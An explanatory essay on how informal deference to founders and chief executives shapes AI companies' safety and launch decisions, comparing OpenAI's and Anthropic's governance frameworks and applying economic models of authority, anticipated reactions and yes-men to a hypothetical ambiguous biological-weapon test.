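# Informal deference to founders and chief executives in AI safety decisions

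## Formal authority and real authority in an AI company

Informal deference to a founder or chief executive means giving way to what that person wants, or seems to want, instead of using one's own judgment or right to decide. In AI companies it matters most for safety decisions, such as whether a new model is too dangerous to release, which safeguards it needs, and how long testing should go on. The leading developers publish policies that assign these decisions to committees and officers, and governments have begun to rely on those policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both its official safety document under a California statute and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outsiders can learn from such documents who has the right to decide, but the person who actually decides may be someone else.

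Suppose a safety committee at an AI company meets to review a new model six days before its announced launch. Most of the tests went well, but the results of one, on whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, came back late and are hard to interpret. The model did better than its predecessor, but the testers had also changed some of the questions. Three more weeks of testing would probably settle it. The chief executive hasn't discussed the review with anyone on the committee. But at a staff meeting the week before, she talked about how much the company had riding on the launch date, and everyone on the committee knows she hopes they will approve it. The committee, which has the formal authority to decide, talks for an hour and approves the launch.

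### The people and the paperwork

The chief executive runs an AI company and answers to its board of directors, which hires her and can fire her. She is often also a founder, and many of the senior staff may owe their jobs to her. A safety team of researchers and engineers tests the models and builds safeguards. It reports its findings to an internal safety committee, which either decides what to do about them or advises whoever does. The board may also delegate safety questions to a committee of its own members.

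OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group inside the company and a Safety and Security Committee of directors on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. As Stokel-Walker reported in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), the directors' committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Shareholders have indirect authority, since they elect some or all of the directors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shareholders elect three of the seven directors, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company picks the other four. None of this necessarily determines who makes the final decision about a particular model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in Anthropic's share prospectus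 explicitly requiring such decisions to go to the board.

That kind of detail belongs in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which AI risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who approves a release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and calls such a document a "frontier safety policy." *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) defines these policies as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR lists an intention to set up internal and external oversight as one of their shared elements, to check whether the company does what it promised.

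OpenAI's framework, a fair example of its kind, covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model itself. For all of these except manipulation, OpenAI has defined three tiers of ability, and it tests each model before deployment to see whether it may have reached a new tier. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, the company commits not to deploy the model until it has added enough protection. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also depends on what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." Such a clause is hard to avoid because tests of new abilities are often ambiguous, but it means the decision falls to a person who has a boss, a board seat or a launch date to meet.

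Few developers have documented much about who would check that person's work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and gave seven of them 0% for the involvement of internal audit, the unit that in other industries checks whether staff followed the company's procedures. It concluded that thin documentation of governance lowers confidence that developers will carry out their commitments consistently. The scores are based on documents and can't show how a company behaves, so a developer with nothing written about audit may still have careful staff.

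### What a right to decide is worth without information

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their first example is the ordinary company, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects proposed by their divisions.

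Aghion and Tirole's explanation is based on who has the information. A principal holds the right to decide, and an agent studies the options and proposes one. The principal can refuse, but if she is poorly informed and the agent's interests don't conflict too much with hers, she can usually expect to do better by agreeing. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management. A safety committee with the right to approve a launch is in the board's position, and the people who want to launch are in management's.

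This example uses invented numbers. A committee can choose among several release plans, which look alike to anyone who hasn't studied the test results. The best plan is worth 100 points to the committee, and releasing nothing is worth zero. At least one plan is so bad that nobody would choose without knowing which plan is which. The launch team has worked with the model for months and has a 90% chance of knowing this. The committee received the file on Friday and has a 20% chance. The team proposes the plan it likes best. In 60% of cases, that plan is also best for the committee. In the other 40%, it is worth zero to the committee, the same as releasing nothing.

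When the committee knows which plan is best, it picks that plan, which contributes 0.2 × 100 = 20 points on average. When it doesn't know, it can accept whatever the team proposes, which contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 60 = 43.2 points. The total is 63.2, before the deduction for the committee's own investigation. A committee that approved only what it could verify would get 20, so an uninformed committee approves the team's proposal. Over a hundred reviews, the minutes would show about 92 approvals, and the launch team would have made the choice in 72 of them.

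Let *B* be the value of the best plan, *E* the committee's chance of being informed, *e* the team's chance of being informed, and *α* the degree to which the team's favorite plan also suits the committee. The committee's payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of investigating.

The result assumes, as Aghion and Tirole acknowledge, that a plan the committee wouldn't have chosen is still no worse than no plan. In safety decisions, people disagree about whether that is true. If the team's plan instead costs the committee 200 points in the 40% of cases where it isn't the committee's best, the average proposal is worth 60 − 80 = −20, and an uninformed committee should refuse it. If the loss is only 100 points, the average is +20 and the committee should approve. The break-even loss is 150 points. The decision therefore depends on how bad the committee believes the bad case to be, and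 a committee that gets its estimate from the launch team is still relying on the team's judgment.

The committee can avoid this problem when the evidence is "hard," meaning that the committee can verify it once somebody hands it over, by refusing to approve anything until the team produces results that rule out the harmful plan. A framework that makes approval depend on completed tests works roughly like this. An assurance from a trusted colleague isn't hard evidence, because the committee cannot check it.

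Trust also affects how closely a committee examines a plan. In the original example, where a poor plan does no harm, each extra percentage point on the committee's chance of being informed is worth 0.46 points. If the overlap of interests rises from 60% to 90%, the same percentage point is worth 0.19. A board that believes its founder wants what it wants therefore sees much less reason to study the test results, and is less likely to find out if that belief is wrong. Deadlines have a similar effect. In the part of the model that deals with urgency, waiting costs money, and the principal is more likely to rubber-stamp a decision the more urgent it is, as with the committee that has six days before a public launch.

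The agent's real authority is not in itself a defect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer checking discourages the agent from finding things out, because he expects the principal to overrule him. A launch team that knows its work will count may do better work. The narrower problem for AI safety is that regulators and the public may take the committee's approval for a second opinion when the committee has only signed off on the launch team's opinion.

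The model also leaves out people who defer because their jobs depend on it. Its principal gives in only because the agent knows more. She doesn't rely on him for her salary, and he can't remove her. But the members of an internal safety committee usually work for the chief executive, and some directors owe their seats to a founder's votes. They may give way even when they fully understand the test results.

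### Where a leader's power comes from

Researchers who study executives typically sort these other pressures by four sources of power: position, ownership, expertise and prestige. Finkelstein (1992) identified these sources in *Power in Top Management Teams*, which used data on 1,763 top managers in three industries to measure their power, which scholars had seldom measured despite often discussing it. The AI industry has clear examples of all four sources, though Finkelstein's managers worked in other industries and in an earlier era.

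Position is the power of rank and title. Elon Musk is the founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. A subordinate who took a technical objection to the chief technical officer, then to the chief executive and then to the chairman would be appealing to Musk each time. Position can also put a leader on the body that reviews his own decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the four directors leading the board's new Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI (2024) announced it. The committee's present chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

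Owners exercise control through votes. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of the voting power in SpaceX when the company filed to go public. Only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that class. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), critics who oversee investment funds observed that Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself.

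Anthropic's founders also have voting control over general shareholder matters, though in a weaker form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned jointly by the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as the public's, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders' share carries no vote on the majority of directors, whom the trust elects, whereas Musk's votes can fill the whole SpaceX board. Neither arrangement directly affects a safety committee's everyday work, but the committee's members know which people the shareholders could remove.

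Expertise gives power to the person who understands what matters most to the company. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and a director from finance or diplomacy will hesitate to contradict him about what a test result means. The people overseeing a chief executive can also have expertise. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, to its Safety and Security Committee. In the numerical example, a member like him raises the committee's own chance of knowing which plan is which.

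Prestige is standing with people outside senior management, such as investors, customers and the press. It may be the hardest kind of real authority to see in advance. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees and investors put pressure on the board.

### Four ways to the same launch

Return to the committee on its Tuesday, and let the model go out on Monday in every version of the story.

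The framework might reserve the final decision for the chief executive and ask the committee only for advice. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A chief executive who weighs the advice and approves the launch is using authority that the documents openly grant her, though some may think it unwise to give her that authority.

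If the committee instead recommends three more weeks of testing and the chief executive launches anyway, she has overridden it. Some frameworks may allow this, in which case she is again using a right she has been granted, but this time she has set aside a recommendation, and there is normally some record of the disagreement.

In another version, the chief executive tells the committee that outside testers have finished and found nothing, when the testing is still under way. The members use their own judgment and reach a decision they wouldn't have reached had they known the truth. She has misinformed them, through dishonesty or carelessness, but they have not deferred to anyone.

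The last version is the one that opened this account. The committee has the right to delay the launch and has seen the ambiguous result. Nobody has given an order or lied. The members approve because they believe the chief executive wants them to.

Only this last case is deference in the strict sense. In the numerical example, the committee rubber-stamps the launch because the launch team probably knows best, which may be a sound use of the committee's own judgment. A useful test for deference is whether the same members, with the same results, would have asked for three more weeks if they had thought the chief executive favored a delay.

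The distinction affects which remedies work. A company can take a decision away from its chief executive by amending the framework, and it can protect a committee from bad information by giving it direct access to the testers. Neither step is enough if the committee already has the right to decide and the information it needs but doesn't use them.

In practice the four overlap. A committee that defers to a leader it admires is unlikely to check what she tells it, which makes it easier to misinform. An advisory committee can defer by recommending what it expects the decision-maker to want. After even one override, members may stop recommending delay because they expect to be overruled again. Aghion and Tirole noted that it is hard to measure real authority by counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates, because people hold back proposals they know won't go through. Two years without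 an override could mean that a chief executive accepts whatever her safety committee recommends, or that the committee recommends only what it thinks she will accept.

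## Who decides under the written safety frameworks

Suppose the model with the late, ambiguous weapons test belonged to OpenAI. The rules on who decides are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 didn't replace them, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the newer document. Stokel-Walker still described the same decision-making chain in November 2026.

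### From test result to launch at OpenAI

The testers would put their results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, such as the change in the questions. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold, or it can recommend a "deep dive," which might mean laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. In biology, the lower of two thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

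If the model has reached that threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible."

The advisory group's recommendations all go to "OpenAI Leadership," which an appendix defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. The appendix says that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster." Sam Altman could therefore launch a model immediately even if the group had asked for three more weeks. Altman or his designee also decides whether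 the safeguards are good enough to satisfy OpenAI's commitment not to deploy an inadequately protected model.

The chief executive or his designee appoints the group's members and its chair, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a reasonable aim. But they also mean that to stay in the group, members need reappointment every year by the person whose launches they review.

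The group does make a few decisions itself. It decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and it approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how an ability could lead to severe harm. These powers let it ensure that a review happens, but it can't make anyone act on the result.

The group also reviews proposed amendments to the framework and makes recommendations, and leadership decides. One clause already allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The clause has no separate approval procedure, so the chief executive would presumably make this judgment too.

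### The directors who can halt a release

The Preparedness Framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the chief executive, "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision where necessary. Someone who read only this document would think the committee's role was to monitor.

The committee's stronger power comes from a later agreement, a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. It accompanied OpenAI's conversion of its commercial arm in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose and the people the company affects alongside profit. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes to safety procedures, and this is the source of its right to halt a release. The memorandum also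 preserves the nonprofit foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Altman can change the Preparedness Framework, subject to the board, but he can't remove the committee's power that way.

The committee can intervene, but the framework doesn't make a launch wait for its consent. If the committee does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. To stop the Monday launch, its members would have six days to learn about the ambiguous test, meet, and agree. The framework sets no deadline for getting the file to them. If the launch needed their signature, a slow or divided committee would delay it.

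Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thought it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits." Two members of the safety committee are better placed to resist this, since Zico Kolter has no seat on the company's board and Paul Christiano attends its meetings without a vote.

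### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under the ordinary procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide, with no committee in between, whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy as a result. They share the report, their decisions and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report.

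Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so most launches fall between them. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The policy has no separate approval procedure for this analysis, though the officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. That approval is the clearest requirement for a launch between reports.

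The value of the second signature depends on whether the officer can refuse to sign. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" but doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can end the appointment, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. An officer who owes the job to the chief executive could still refuse, but doing so would take more courage than the policy suggests.

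Under the policy, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if an argument about *marginal* risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead with a risky release. Such an argument holds that the developer's model adds little to the dangers other developers are already creating. On paper this is a stronger check than the OpenAI committee's right to intervene, because the report isn't approved unless both bodies act. But someone must first judge whether the argument plays a major role, and the policy leaves judgment calls about how to interpret it to the officer. A report that relied mainly on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards, and mentioned competitors only in passing, could go through with the usual two signatures.

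Outside experts would normally comment on an Anthropic Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer had approved it. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review in other cases. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could still embarrass the company or change its next decision.

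| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who comment on the draft |
| Decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Must also consent | Nobody | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Can reverse or halt | Board; Safety and Security Committee | No specific right in the policy; the board has its general power over management |
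| Amends the rules | Chief executive or designee, subject to reversal by the board | Board, after consulting the trust |

OpenAI's directors have an explicit right to stop a launch, but its chief executive can change the framework unless the directors object. Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval to change its policy, but the policy doesn't give the board a specific procedure for stopping an ordinary launch.

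### How Anthropic's pause pledge ended

The amendment rule mattered in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Someone had to decide what was acceptable, but a chief executive who went ahead without those measures would have been breaking a published promise.

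Version 3.0 removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In the policy itself, it argued more specifically that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

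This argument about competition is reasonable and may be right, but the change also affects decision rights. Under the old rule, the decision-makers had to wait, whereas now they mostly have to weigh risks against benefits. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in limited circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic must match their protections first. Anthropic judges whether these conditions hold, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

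An April 2026 revision to Anthropic's policy clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A voluntary pause may protect the public as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but the people who chose it can end it unless one of the policy's conditions for delay applies.

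Under the current rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous version. Under that rule, the trustees could argue against removing the pledge in the February revision, but they couldn't veto its removal. Anthropic's public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) gives the date and content of each change but not the directors' votes or the trustees' advice.

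The revisions have gone in different directions. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because they changed too often for the board to pre-approve them. In April 2026 it gave the trust its powers over external review. The board approved those powers after consulting the trust, and it could remove them the same way.

### Choosing the directors

The trust's main power lies outside the safety policy. Under the original design, a special class of shares, Class T, let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that they can remove those directors. Trustees who disliked a release could therefore replace the directors who supervise Amodei, but they couldn't ordinarily stop the release themselves. The 2026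 prospectus denies them authority over strategy and daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

In October 2026 four of the trust's five seats were filled. Lichtenberg lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like these may be excellent at choosing directors, but if a Risk Report needed their approval, they would depend heavily on others to interpret the test results.

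Control of most board seats also doesn't guarantee a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), describes the board shortly before the company went public, when the trust had filled three of its four seats. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred stock had elected. The vacancy left the trust without a majority, and if the six directors had split evenly, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote. That tie-break may not have survived, because Anthropic was expected to amend its certificate again before the offering.

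The founders' special share, which decides who fills the seats that the trust doesn't, lapses only after their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes only on limited matters.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both of them to the board. The committee has no assigned step in the release procedure, and the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention it, though the board may have given it powers elsewhere.

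### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that three other large developers published in 2025 were less exact about who made the final decision. Google DeepMind's February version called for corporate bodies, such as an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, to review and approve a response plan once a model reached a warning level. It didn't specify which body had final authority. Meta's framework of the same month let "a leadership team" request more testing, require more safeguards or approve a release, but didn't name the team's members. In August xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, though responsibility for reducing a danger doesn't by itself include the right to stop a launch.

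Voting control makes these gaps more important at Meta and xAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting rights at Meta. These give him a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who try to stop him, as Musk can at SpaceX, which owns xAI. An unnamed leadership team at Meta would include Zuckerberg or answer to him, and a risk owner at xAI ultimately works for Musk.

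Independent ratings provide little of the missing detail, since the low audit scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* don't measure who wins a disagreement. Anthropic commits to having an outside party review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the decisions were good, so a reckless launch with both signatures could pass.

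OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information. For major deployments, the company promises to publish its own reasons for going ahead but doesn't commit to publishing the group's recommendation, so the public might not learn that the group had asked for more time.

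## How staff act on what they think the leader wants

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the right to ask for more testing, but its members might not do so if they think the chief executive wants to launch. This would be anticipatory compliance, which means acting on a guess about what a leader wants, without instruction. It can settle a safety question before the question reaches anyone with the authority to decide it.

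In the story of the ambiguous weapons test, staff could start acting on what they think the chief executive wants before the committee even meets. A week earlier, she tells them how much depends on the launch date. She may only mean to motivate them, but the researcher running the test infers that a delay would make her unhappy. He had planned to call the result inconclusive and ask for three more weeks. Instead he writes that it was broadly in line with expectations and that some follow-up work would be useful. The head of the safety team reads this and asks the committee to choose between launching on Monday with the usual safeguards and launching on Monday with closer monitoring. The committee chooses closer monitoring.

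The chief executive sees a unanimous recommendation that she likes. She doesn't know that anyone considered a delay, so she has no reason to talk differently before the next launch. If someone had asked her for the three weeks, she might have agreed.

### Influence without a visible decision

The political scientist Friedrich (1937) argued in *Constitutional Government and Politics* that most influence changes what people do without any outward sign, because they work out beforehand how the influential person would react. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

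Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. Asked how much public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe could name only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked the officials' almost daily discussions of how Parliament and the public would react to each possible move. They rarely had to reverse a policy because they had already avoided the ones that would cause trouble. Before the First World War, the prospect of the cabinet falling shaped British policy, although the cabinet never had to resign over it. The foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to say whether Britain would fight on the side of France and Russia because he believed that saying so would bring the cabinet down.

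Friedrich hypothesized, based on historical examples, that a person or group that has forced even one reversal probably influences many other decisions in the same setting. If he is right, one override at an AI company could discourage many later requests for delay.

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) makes a similar argument against the political scientist Robert Dahl's study of who held power in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl recorded who got proposals through or vetoed them in important decisions. One citizens' commission had neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, which Dahl took as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might be so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. Dahl himself had noted the mayor's skill at estimating what the commission would accept.

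"Two Faces of Power," by Bachrach and Baratz, describes the second face as the ability to keep a question from coming up for decision by sustaining values and procedures that exclude it. When this works best, an observer can't connect it to any particular decision. Bachrach and Baratz added that the people who dominate may not know they do, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. A chief executive with this kind of power could truthfully testify that she never pressured a safety committee.

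An override normally leaves two conflicting documents, the recommendation and the decision. With anticipatory compliance, nobody writes the conflicting recommendation. An auditor would find that the committee's recommendation matched the chief executive's decision, and would find no instruction in her email. The only trace might be an early draft of the test report, if the researcher kept one.

The lack of a trace is also a serious problem for the theory. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had not separated covert control from a more general bias in how a community works, and that their approach was no help in studying real cases. If a record without disagreement counts as proof that a leader dominates her staff, no record could show that she doesn't.

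Staff may also influence the leader. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) points out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it will pass has a perfect success rate but doesn't necessarily have power over Congress. Likewise, if a safety committee has never refused a launch, the chief executive may dominate the committee, or she may have held back every launch she expected it to refuse.

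### Why reports drift toward the boss's opinion

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that the way a company rewards people can be enough to make subordinates tell a leader what she already thinks, even if they aren't timid. The theory applies to work that a superior has to judge for herself because she has no objective measure of its quality.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own, and nobody will ever find out the right answer. She wants to reward the employee for working hard, but she can only check how close his estimate comes to hers. This encourages effort, since a careful estimate will usually be closer to hers than a careless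 one. But the employee can get even closer by finding out what she thinks, and she will reward him for that too.

Rewards that motivate a subordinate to work also motivate him to conform to his boss's views. Prendergast concluded that some companies may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Conformity is also likely to make decisions more centralized, presumably because a boss gains less by delegating to people who repeat her views. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a later paper that applies the theory to executives, describes two risks for a subordinate whose findings contradict the boss. She may doubt his competence, or she may scrutinize his reasoning, which loses him goodwill.

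A simplified illustration, with invented numbers and a formula that isn't Prendergast's, shows what stronger incentives can do. A researcher privately rates a model's danger at 8 out of 10 and thinks the chief executive would put it at 4. If he reports a rating of *r*, he loses *b*(*r* − 4)² in pay and career prospects for differing from her, and *c*(*r* − 8)² in discomfort for misreporting what he found. His total loss is smallest when

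*r* = (4*b* + 8*c*) / (*b* + *c*).

If his career doesn't depend on her opinion, *b* is zero and he reports 8. He reports 6 if *b* equals *c*, and 4.8 if *b* is four times *c*. In general, he gives her view a weight of *k* = *b*/(*b* + *c*), which rises toward 1 as more of his career depends on pleasing her. At an AI company, *b* might depend on a bonus, a promotion or, as at OpenAI, yearly reappointment to the group that reviews the chief executive's launches.

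Economists Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) questioned whether conformity is inevitable. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they showed that a well-designed contract can get an employee both to work hard and to report truthfully. The conflict between effort and honesty therefore comes from particular contracts, but a company still has to write a better one to avoid it.

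*Yes-Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, models employees competing for a promotion. In the model, employees become yes-men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterward. Decisions about catastrophic risk often meet both conditions. A founder may have held firm views about AI for years, and if a launch goes well, nobody learns whether the AI system was safe or the company was lucky. Larger rewards don't always make the problem worse, because in the paper's model a company may respond to yes-men by making the promotion worth more.

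Another objection, from Hanson, is that the bosses of real yes-men usually make their opinions clear, whereas in Prendergast's model a boss who wants honest work should hide hers until the reports are in. *Why Yes Men* suggests they do this because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Even a chief executive has to impress investors and customers. In the launch story, the chief executive could hardly have hidden her preference, because the company had already announced the date.

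Subordinates may also distort their advice when they want almost the same thing as the boss. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more about several projects than the person choosing among them. He shares her preferences among the projects but gives no weight to what she gains by rejecting them all. If rejection is moderately attractive to her, he tends to recommend a project that looks better to her, even when another would be better for both of them. A head of safety might believe that a three-week laboratory study is the best way to resolve an ambiguous result, but propose a two-day questionnaire because he expects the chief executive to refuse the study and do nothing.

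### What five reviewers are worth

Companies often ask several people to review a risk because their independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If the reviewers all lean toward the leader's opinion, much of that benefit disappears.

As an illustration, suppose five reviewers each estimate how dangerous a model is. Each one is right on average, with an independent error of variance 1. (Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around the truth.) The leader has also formed a view, and its error is independent of theirs and has the same variance. Each reviewer reports a blend, with weight *k* on the leader's view and 1 − *k* on his own finding. The average of the five reports then has a variance of

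(1 − *k*)²/5 + *k*².

Adding reviewers shrinks the first term but not the second, because every reviewer has taken on the same error from the leader. Dividing 1 by the variance gives the number of independent reviewers the panel is equivalent to.

| Weight on the leader's view (*k*) | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent reviewers | Spread among the five reports (standard deviation) |
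|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | about 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | about 1.5 | 0.2 |

As *k* rises from 0 to 0.8, the reports move five times closer together, while the typical error of their average nearly doubles. Someone reading the file would see five experts in close agreement and might feel reassured. Hiring more reviewers would hardly help, since at *k* = 0.8 the average of even fifty reports has a variance of 0.64.

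The example also assumes that the leader is unbiased. If she underestimates the danger by two points because she wants the launch so much, the average with *k* = 0.8 will be 1.6 points too low, no matter how many people review the model.

A little deference improves the estimate, because the leader's opinion contains information. With *k* at one-sixth, the variance falls to about 0.17, which makes the panel as good as six independent reviewers. Any weight on her opinion between zero and one-third is better than ignoring her. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, likewise explain some conformity as a sensible response to the information in a superior's instruction, even when a subordinate's own evidence contradicts the instruction. They also describe "no-men," who may disobey because defiance makes them look talented. A safety researcher could similarly exaggerate a danger to seem independent,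 so a company can't assume its most outspoken reviewer is its most accurate.

### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Some people keep quiet without calculating how speaking up would affect their careers. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined what employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The first of their four studies used interviews at a large corporation and found that such beliefs lay behind people's reluctance to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. The second used a survey to see how common the same beliefs were elsewhere.

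Detert and Edmondson identified five beliefs, which improved their ability to explain silence at work:

- The boss identifies with the present way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

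The belief that staff need solid data before speaking up is especially a problem for AI safety, because an ambiguous test result isn't solid data, and the purpose of asking for three more weeks is to get some. A researcher who follows this rule will stay quiet until he has the data and no longer needs the delay, or until the model is already out. The rules against embarrassing the boss and going over her head would discourage him from raising the result at a staff meeting or taking it to the board.

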